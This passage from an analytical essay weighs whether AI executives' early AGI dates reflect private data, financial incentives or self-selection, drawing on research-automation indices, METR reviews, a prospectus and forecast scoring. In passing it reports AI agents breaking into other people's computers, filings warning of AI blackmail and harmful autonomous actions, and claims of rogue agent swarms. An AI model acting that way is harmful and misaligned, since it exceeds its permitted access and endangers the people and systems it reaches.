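| A laboratory's next model is much better than its last | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 13% |
| An executive who has seen the data gives an early date | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| AI has doubled the pace of a laboratory's research | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
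| Something that would bring her to Hassabis's view | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

A ratio of 9 is hard to reach because the evidence must have at most a one-in-nine chance of turning up if AGI isn't close. Laboratories have had an impressive unreleased model in most recent years, so having one now gives a ratio far below 9. Several weaker pieces of evidence could together reach 9, but only if they are independent, and a second good model from the same laboratory adds little to the first. The typical LEAP expert, who gives AGI about a 7% chance by 2030, would need a ratio of 13.

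An executive's forecast is also evidence of what he has seen. That evidence is weak if he would have given an early date anyway, as an executive who is raising money might.

### How far ahead companies can see

OpenAI was running experiments on Astra by 20 July 2026, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), and began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's staff therefore had Astra at least six weeks before customers did, and probably longer, because a large training run can take three months or more and researchers can test a model before the run ends. Six months is a generous guess at how far ahead of customers staff usually are, though safety pauses like the one OpenAI made that summer could lengthen the gap.

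Someone with a six-month lead knows now what outsiders will learn in half a year. The past movement of outsiders' dates gives a rough idea of how much such a preview is worth:

| Forecasters | Period | Move to an earlier date | Average move in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 months | 6 months |
| Published researchers | October 2023 to December 2024 | 5 years | About 2 years |
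| Published researchers | Summer 2022 to October 2023 | 13 years | About 5½ years |

The last row covers the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the researchers' forecasts changed fastest. The Metaculus date moved later during 2025, so early access to that year's models might instead have moved a forecast later.

Seeing an unreleased model helps much more in predicting next year's benchmark scores than in predicting whether AGI will arrive by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on a LEAP survey from late 2025, found that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the newest problems. That was only five of 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between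 them. Still, an OpenAI employee with a few weeks' notice of the result would have had a large advantage over the panel on that question.

### What companies have published about their own research

Information about research speed can stay hidden much longer than a model, because a company never has to release it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". In September 2026 the two leading companies released more of this information.

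Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model, Claude, does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

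To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic relied on its own models to grade their work. The index measures how closely people supervise the work, not how fast it gets done.

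Suppose the 26% of tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time. If Claude now did them instantly and nothing else changed, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double the overall pace, the remaining 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. That is possible, since Claude helps with most of that work too, but the index doesn't show whether it has happened.

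OpenAI published measures of its research activity. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, but so was the computing power available to run them. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

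In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. This supports Hassabis in his argument with Amodei about whether AI can choose what to work on, but only weakly, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than writing its code. OpenAI's agents also still needed frequent human help on tasks of four to eight hours. Details like these can lead outsiders to expect transformative AI later, so publishing private information doesn't always favour the executives.

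### From productivity to pace

To forecast AGI, an outsider needs to know how much faster the models are improving, and experts disagree about how to work that out from productivity figures. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed gain was fourfold, doubling progress would take a gain of about fortyfold by that estimate. Greenblatt guessed that about fivefold would be enough, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold. The same internal figure could therefore mean that AI had barely changed the pace of progress or that it had almost doubled it. Greenblatt also doubted that the fourfold gain was real.

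METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because, in METR's experience, people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

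METR's November report on Anthropic is the best test so far of what outsiders find when they look inside an AI company. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It acknowledged that the speed-up might apply only to tasks a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent progress look larger.

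This is hard to reconcile with the company's spring estimate. If the pace has doubled, then either the productivity gain grew about tenfold in roughly half a year, or Anthropic's conversion was much too cautious, or the tests exaggerate the speed-up. Greenblatt's conversion fits the result better. On his numbers, if staff productivity alone caused the doubling, the productivity gain would be about fivefold, more than the fourfold gain that he said would radically shorten his timelines.

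### Do people with access give earlier dates?

The November report gave a rate of progress but no date for AGI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised it as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. A reader could accept both findings and expect AGI in either 2028 or 2036. Chan and Huamani also report some disagreement within METR's team, whose members had seen the same data.

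The closest thing to a METR forecast is Thomas Kwa's model of AI research automation, which gives a date of about 2032, roughly four years after Clark's median for a similar milestone. Kwa built the model in February, before METR's review of Anthropic, and he might choose an earlier date now. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models before release, mostly publishes measurements of what models can do rather than dates.

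Employees of AI companies also have access, so if access produced early dates, they should give earlier dates than academics. The surveys provide only weak evidence that they do. Industry staff on LEAP made forecasts similar to those of its other experts, though those comparisons weren't about the AGI date, and ESPAI probably reached too few people at the leading companies to test this. Laboratory staff were less sceptical about explosive growth than the academics Field and colleagues interviewed. Anthropic's staff were also far more optimistic than the American public about a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but nobody asked academics who study AI that question.

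Where laboratory staff do expect faster progress than outsiders, inside information may not be the reason. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, so staff would expect it sooner than outsiders even if they learned nothing there.

Company heads are a better test in one respect, because all of them can see internal models and data. Yet Amodei and Hassabis gave dates at Davos that were years apart. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were both building leading models, so Amodei probably didn't have decisive evidence that Hassabis lacked. Amodei and Clark also differ, though both work at Anthropic. Private information can't easily explain such large differences between people who have it.

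### A paper that both sides signed

On 28 September 2026, 22 people published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed in a personal capacity. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes, among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI. The signatories agreed that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They noted that in some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI can complete research projects that take people months.

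The signatories' main calculation concerns what would happen after full automation. It uses the returns to research effort, or *r*, which compares how much extra research labour speeds up progress with how much harder each further improvement is to find. If *r* is above 1, better AI researchers improve the next generation faster than the problems get harder, so progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress fades. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

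Averaged over those three areas, the estimates imply that each doubling in software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Software quality here means roughly how much AI a given amount of computing can produce. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

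The signatories list reasons for doubt. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from extra chips. The calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data, and assumes that AI has already automated all the research. The signatories also cite a July analysis led by Tom Cunningham, which found that AI's productivity gains hadn't yet reached the level needed for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They add that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

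Almost none of the information in the paper was private, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that people with the same information reach the same view. The estimates of *r* measure research labour by counting authors on published papers. The date of mid-2028 comes from extending METR's public time horizons. Even the number of AI researchers that OpenAI could run at once, between 2 million and 200 million, starts from an outside estimate of the company's computing power, although OpenAI's chief scientist is one of the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the figures about their own research.

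The signatories ask governments to require disclosure of the missing data, including how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Without that data, the signatories can't estimate *r* well. So company scientists and academics could agree on the public evidence and still not know what the private evidence would show.

The agreement is also loose, because "possibly all" has no probability attached. One signatory could think full automation within a few years is 10% likely and another 70%. People who disagreed didn't have to sign, and Yann LeCun took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The signatories don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders either. Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Dawn Song signed as a Berkeley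 researcher, but 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, describes her as a vice-president at Meta.

### How many years private information could explain

The dates came before much of the evidence that now supports them. In January 2025, when Amodei was already predicting 2026 or 2027, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic approved. Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, a month after Davos. Amodei may have had other private evidence, such as results from larger training runs, but he can't have based his original prediction on the measures Anthropic has since published.

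The six-month preview is the best basis for estimating, in years, how much private information could shift a forecast. At the rate researchers revised their dates in 2023 and 2024, six months would shift a forecast by about two years, and at the fastest rate on record, by five or six. Private information of this kind could therefore explain between a sixth and a half of the 12-year gap between Hassabis and published researchers, and at most about a fifth of his 27-year gap with LEAP.

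Data about research speed could add to this, but how much depends on what is still hidden. On the invented figures above, learning that Anthropic's pace had doubled would raise Lena's probability from 10% to 23%. To reach 50%, she would need further evidence with a ratio of about 3.4. Anthropic may have such evidence in the data it redacted from METR's report, so the lack of stronger public evidence is a poor reason to think none exists.

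Outsiders may soon see more of the private evidence. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its systems and data comparable to its employees' access. If the evaluators forecast AGI before they start and again after a few months with this access, the change in their dates would directly measure how much the private evidence matters.

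## Do money, recruitment and self-selection explain the early dates?

Executives' inside knowledge of their companies can't fully explain their early dates, which critics usually attribute to money. But saying that an executive has an incentive to predict an early date can mean different things, and only some of them make the forecast less trustworthy.

An executive exaggerates if he gives an earlier date than the one he believes. He is biased if he believes his date but wouldn't have reached it without a career and a shareholding that depend on it. Selection works differently. If people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who found and join AI companies, their dates will be early even if money has never influenced them. These explanations predict different things:

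| Explanation | Date before he joined or founded a company | Date when a false one carries a penalty | Date after he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Later | Later, or missing | Later at once |
| Bias | Later | Still early | Later, perhaps after some years |
| Selection | Already early | Still early | Still early |

The explanations can also combine. A founder may have expected AGI early, come to expect it even sooner once he was running a laboratory, and then given investors a date a year earlier than the one he believed.

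### What an early date is worth to a company

An early date helps a company raise money because it justifies spending that current sales can't. Anthropic has contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the obligations equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the previous one, partly because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Investors have little reason to fund the obligations if they expect AI to remain a useful office tool, but may think them cheap if they expect it to do most office work by 2030. However, the company wasn't short of cash, since at the end of June it still held about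 $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to a reading of its share prospectus on the blog thezvi.

Early dates also help with hiring, since a researcher who thinks AGI is near will want to work where people are building it. In the prospectus, Anthropic's founders presented the company's mission as an advantage in attracting talent, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Early dates probably influence customers less, because the largest can test the models themselves. Five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

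The effect on regulation is harder to judge. A government that expects AGI within two years has reason to listen to the few companies that could build it, and to adopt rules those companies helped to write. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik has argued that the rules the big AI firms propose amount to self-regulation. But an early date can frighten voters into demanding much stricter rules. Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

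A missed date also damages trust in the executive who predicted it, and Anthropic has a financial stake in its chief executive's reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists Amodei's reputation among the risks the company disclosed.

An executive risks much more by giving a precise date than a vague one. Nobody can hold an executive to "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer", yet it attracts almost as much attention as a firm forecast. So incentives probably favour dates that are both early and vague, as most of the executives' dates are. But honest people are also vague when they are unsure, so vagueness alone doesn't reveal a motive.

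### The contract that turned on AGI

For several years OpenAI had an unusually direct incentive to declare AGI early. When Microsoft invested in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI and that OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the most valuable models. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

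In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so it still stood to gain financially from that confirmation. In April 2026 they changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress.

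Four months after the April change, Altman promised a system he would consider AGI. By then, declaring AGI no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, so the clause can't explain his date. It may help explain OpenAI's earlier interest in controlling the definition of AGI. Even then, OpenAI stood to gain under the contract from declaring that AGI had arrived, and a forecast was useful only as a bargaining threat.

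### Anthropic's prospectus

A share sale is a useful test for exaggeration, because American law punishes false statements to investors much more severely than false statements at a conference. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the officers who sign it are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated carefully. The 1995 law that protects companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can also count as a false statement if the person giving it doesn't believe it.

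Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims when they review such a draft. Anthropic amended the draft five times before it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

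Anthropic's language to investors was milder than Amodei's public statements and much less specific about timing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, set one of his September warnings beside the company's passages for investors on the same danger. The closest IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* comes to giving a date is a paraphrase saying that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quoted the company on economic disruption.

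| Subject | Amodei in public, 2026 | Anthropic to investors, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that builds AI | The loop could give AI better than humans at everything in one to two years | "Near-future" models could substantially automate AI development |
| Rogue AI | Within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
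| Jobs | Half of entry-level office jobs could go by 2030 | Disruption like that from earlier technologies, "but greater in magnitude" |

The vague term "near-future", which could mean 2027 or 2031, is only weak evidence that Amodei was exaggerating. His lawyers would have wanted wording like this whether he was exaggerating or believed every date he gave, because a sincere forecast can still be wrong and a disappointed shareholder can still sue. Suppose an exaggerating company would leave dates out 95% of the time and a sincere one 85% of the time. Then vagueness is only about 1.1 times as likely from the exaggerating company, and someone who thought exaggeration 50% likely should raise that estimate to about 53%.

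One sentence in the prospectus seems to conflict with Amodei's dates. According to IBTimes Australia, the company told investors that it doesn't expect revenue to keep rising at its recent pace. Revenue for the first half of the year rose from $1.2 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $3 trillion in the first half of 2028, which over a full year is a fifth of the American economy. Someone who expected AI to be better than everyone at everything by then might not rule this out. But hardly any lawyer would let a company leave investors expecting thirteenfold growth, so the sentence is weak evidence of what the founders believe.

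On the blog thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to close the loop in which AI improves AI, and the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei described the same mechanism at Davos, and Anthropic repeated it where it could be sued over its claims. This supports the view that Amodei believes in the loop, but it doesn't show that he believes the loop will close by 2028.

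Existing shareholders also had a chance to sell. They planned to sell 23.6 million of the 825 million shares on offer, or less than 3%, at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. At the top of that range, the company would be worth $1.405 trillion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Insiders who thought hype had inflated the price would want to sell much more, but banks commonly limit such sales, so the small planned sale is also weak evidence of what insiders believed.

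### Warnings as advertising

Executives also warned about their own technology in 2026, which seems to conflict with promoting it. Days after the confidential filing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", meaning that warning people a product is dangerously powerful also tells them it is powerful.

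If warnings of catastrophe attract investors, Anthropic should have been most alarming in its prospectus. The evidence is mixed. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (28%), compared with 38 of more than 250 (about 15%) in SpaceX's. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A long list also protects a company in court. On thezvi, a writer who takes extinction risk seriously argues that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. The tone is better evidence than the page count, because lawyers add pages whatever the founders think. If that reading is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to have thought that fear would attract investors.

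Amodei's September call to pace development required little of Anthropic. The company committed to admitting outside evaluators, but told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone. On 16 November, the day before it published its price range, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its first frontier models since the call, according to Rzeczpospolita. Anthropic reported that the models had passed strict safety tests. A slowdown that binds everyone would also protect the companies in front, so a leader who cared only about profit might ask for one. OpenAI gave up more when it paused work on its most capable models, but the pause isn't evidence about AGI dates, because its agents had broken into other people's computers and that would be a reason to stop even if it expected AGI in 2045.

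People can also sincerely hold beliefs that serve their interests. A passage collected by White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, argues that the company's safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". On this account, the staff believe that they alone take superintelligence seriously enough, and this belief leads them to excuse one convenient decision after another. A legal penalty for insincere statements can't detect this kind of bias, because biased people believe what they say.

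### People who left

Former employees are a better test, since they no longer need to please an employer. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. At the time he expected this to cost him equity that he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. He has kept giving early dates since. He also expected early dates before he joined in 2022, and in 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario in which AI advanced quickly. This is what we would expect if AI companies attract people who already hold such views.

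Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to The State of AI, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up that equity makes it hard to doubt his sincerity, but he was warning about danger, and the quoted words include no date.

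These cases come from a biased sample. An employee who concludes that AGI is twenty years away has no reason to resign with a public warning, and may take another job without any press coverage. Karpathy is one of the few well-known leavers with a later date, about a decade away, which is earlier than LEAP's forecasts but later than Amodei's. A fair test would be to ask everyone who left a leading laboratory in a given year for a forecast, and ask again two or three years later. If working at a laboratory biases people toward early dates, the leavers' dates should drift later than those of colleagues who stayed.

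Kokotajlo now has his own incentive to forecast early dates, because his forecasting group became famous for a scenario set in 2027 and would attract less attention if he moved his forecast to 2045. But he moved his dates later for a time after publishing the scenario, which someone protecting a reputation for early dates would have avoided.

### Who starts an AI company

Some founders' dates came before the large sums now at stake. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis in 2010. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, although Google had since bought DeepMind and language models had become a huge business. If money drove his forecast, it should have changed as the sums grew. Hassabis has also described DeepMind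 as a 20-year project from the start, which implies 2030, the year he gave at Davos.

Selection doesn't need to be extreme to produce the pattern seen today. Only about 15% of researchers in 2023 gave dates as early as the company heads' dates. Suppose people with such early dates are 20 times as likely as other researchers to end up running an AGI company. They would then make up 78% of the people running one (0.15 × 20 = 3, against 0.85 for everyone else), and the chance that four leaders all have early dates would be 0.78⁴, or about 37%. The factor of 20 is invented, but it seems modest, because someone who expects AGI in 2070 is unlikely to build a business around it.

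*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. It found no clear difference between experts and non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The data didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, which would be a form of wishful thinking.

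AI Impacts later analysed a version of the same collection, separating people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. The AGI researchers gave earlier dates, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by at least sixty among the least optimistic. AI Impacts concluded that selection could bias such predictions by decades. Armstrong and Sotala could easily have missed this because they put both kinds of researcher in one group. Superior knowledge among AGI researchers is unlikely to explain a gap of decades, because most of these predictions came from years when nobody had a method that worked.

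People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so it is unsurprising that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all expect it within a few years, just as it is unsurprising that people who open restaurants expect them to succeed. This makes the executives' agreement weaker evidence for an early date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong, because someone who correctly expected AGI before others did might well start a company.

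Incentives also don't determine what an individual will say. Erdil co-founded an AI start-up and would gain from excitement about automation, yet he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at only 20%, less than half of Kokotajlo's figure.

### The assessors' own incentives

Some of the outside assessors also have a funder with views on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and 80,000 Hours have all received money from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), a foundation that regards advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. If funders' views influenced the results, these groups should give early dates. The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, give one of the latest, so the funding probably hasn't changed the answers much.

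Recruitment may have had more effect. In the institute's 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The two groups differed in many other ways, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if recruitment had an effect.

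Other pressures push assessors toward later dates. Researchers remember earlier decades when the field promised too much and lost its funding. A professor also risks more criticism for wrongly predicting AGI for 2028 than for wrongly predicting 2050, because most of her colleagues would share the later mistake. Some sceptics have a financial interest too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds world models as an alternative to LLMs, so he gains if investors believe that LLMs are a dead end. Critics attribute the same kind of incentive to Altman, and in both cases it is a poor reason to dismiss the argument.

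The reward for seeming moderate is hard to measure, but older predictions hint at it. A date about twenty years away is near enough to be interesting and too far off to embarrass anyone soon. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. That range includes the dates published researchers gave in 2023 (24 years away) and 2024 (18 years), as well as those of the LEAP superforecasters (21 years) and LEAP experts (24 years). Executives' dates used to fit this pattern better, since Legg's 2028 was 17 years away when he repeated it in 2011. The match could be a coincidence, or twenty years could be the best estimate this time. But a group that has said "about twenty years" since the 1950s would say it again now whether or not AGI was close.

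Anonymity and payment should weaken this pull. AI Impacts keeps researchers' answers anonymous, so nobody gains a reputation for good sense by choosing 2045. LEAP pays partly for accuracy, but an expert who says 2050 can't learn her score on that question for decades, so the money gives her little reason to differ from her colleagues. The institute could pay for short-range questions on which people who expect 2028 and people who expect 2050 should disagree, such as how much AI research will run without human direction by the end of 2027. Both enthusiasts and assessors who are only being cautious would then lose money within a year or two.

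## Whose forecasts have been closer so far?

It is too early to score forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but many of the people who made them also made predictions about 2025 and 2026, some of which can now be checked. Panels and surveys mostly expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, while company leaders expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. The cautious forecasters have been more accurate about jobs and economic growth.

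### Short-range forecasts as a proxy

A distant AGI date usually depends on an assumption about how fast AI will improve. Nadia, an invented forecaster, thinks AGI is ten doublings away on some measure of ability and expects each doubling to take seven months, which puts AGI nearly six years off. If each doubling takes only four months, AGI is a little over three years off. She can find out within a year, because at the faster pace the measure will have grown eightfold, compared with the slightly more than threefold growth she expected. So people who keep underestimating progress a year ahead probably also expect AGI too late.

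That inference fails if AGI isn't ten doublings away. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computing it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how long the industry would need to reach that amount. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that her premises have held up impressively, including that progress would come from ever more computing, but that her date in the 2050s was about twenty years too late. Judging her forecast by its premises would therefore have led people to trust the wrong date. Alexander's verdict is provisional too, since he is comparing her date with other people's current forecasts.

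Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the same difficulty with METR's time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They want to know when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but they don't know which time horizon that corresponds to, or whether any finite one does.

Forecasters need published results to score their predictions against, so they tend to ask about tests whose answers a computer can check, and AI is especially good at those. Results from the same period also tend to move together. If progress speeds up for a year, someone who always predicts fast progress will look right on twenty questions, although all twenty may reflect the same speed-up.

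### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

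Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, had argued for short timelines before he scored the forecasts. In March 2025 he published an article claiming a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing executives' hype. His finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow supports that article, and he chose which forecasts to include. He is more convincing when he scores himself, because he admits that his own forecasts were too slow too. He joined LEAP in August 2025. Of the five LEAP forecasts he graded, three were compatible with the results so far and two were much too low.

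He says he missed partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low test score can rise. Going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer, so a model that has just gained two points may soon gain ten.

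### Panels and researchers

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | Todd, more optimistic than most of LEAP: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026 | At least 33% |
| Longest task at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
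| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Simple Python code | ESPAI, 2022: about 2027 | Arguably possible by 2023 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | ESPAI, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

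The panel's clearest miss was its forecast for FrontierMath. In LEAP's first survey, only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of a score of 90% or more by 2030, but the best score passed 90% more than three years early. Some of the jump may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI, which runs it, addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If an official answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem got no credit until the answer was fixed.

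The median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was too low, though the error looks smaller in problems than in percentages. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one of the 15 hard problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so a forecast of 14% meant that the best model would soon solve two. GPT-5.2 solved five, three more than expected. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps partly because the problems change every quarter.

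On task length, the experts seem to have extended the old trend. Starting from April's record of 1.5 hours, doubling every seven months would give about 3.4 hours by the end of December, the experts' median. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. The May record had already passed the public's median, but not the experts' or the superforecasters'. Both groups probably expected progress to be too slow, though the question doesn't close until the end of the year.

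An earlier comparison suggests that this wasn't just one unusual year. In September 2025 the institute published a paper showing that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress on three older tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

Some outsiders did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey that asked for the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research engineering and fairly close for fixing software bugs. They were too low for simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and about 20 points too low for hacking challenges. So Todd's "almost everyone" is too broad for one-year forecasts, but the larger errors in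 this survey also underestimated progress.

The published researchers' record is harder to grade because of how AI Impacts worded its questions. Grace and colleagues explain that a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory chose to. A task can therefore become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it. If models could already write simple Python code in 2023, the task had been feasible since 2022 at the latest, and even the researchers' revised date of 2025 was about three years late.

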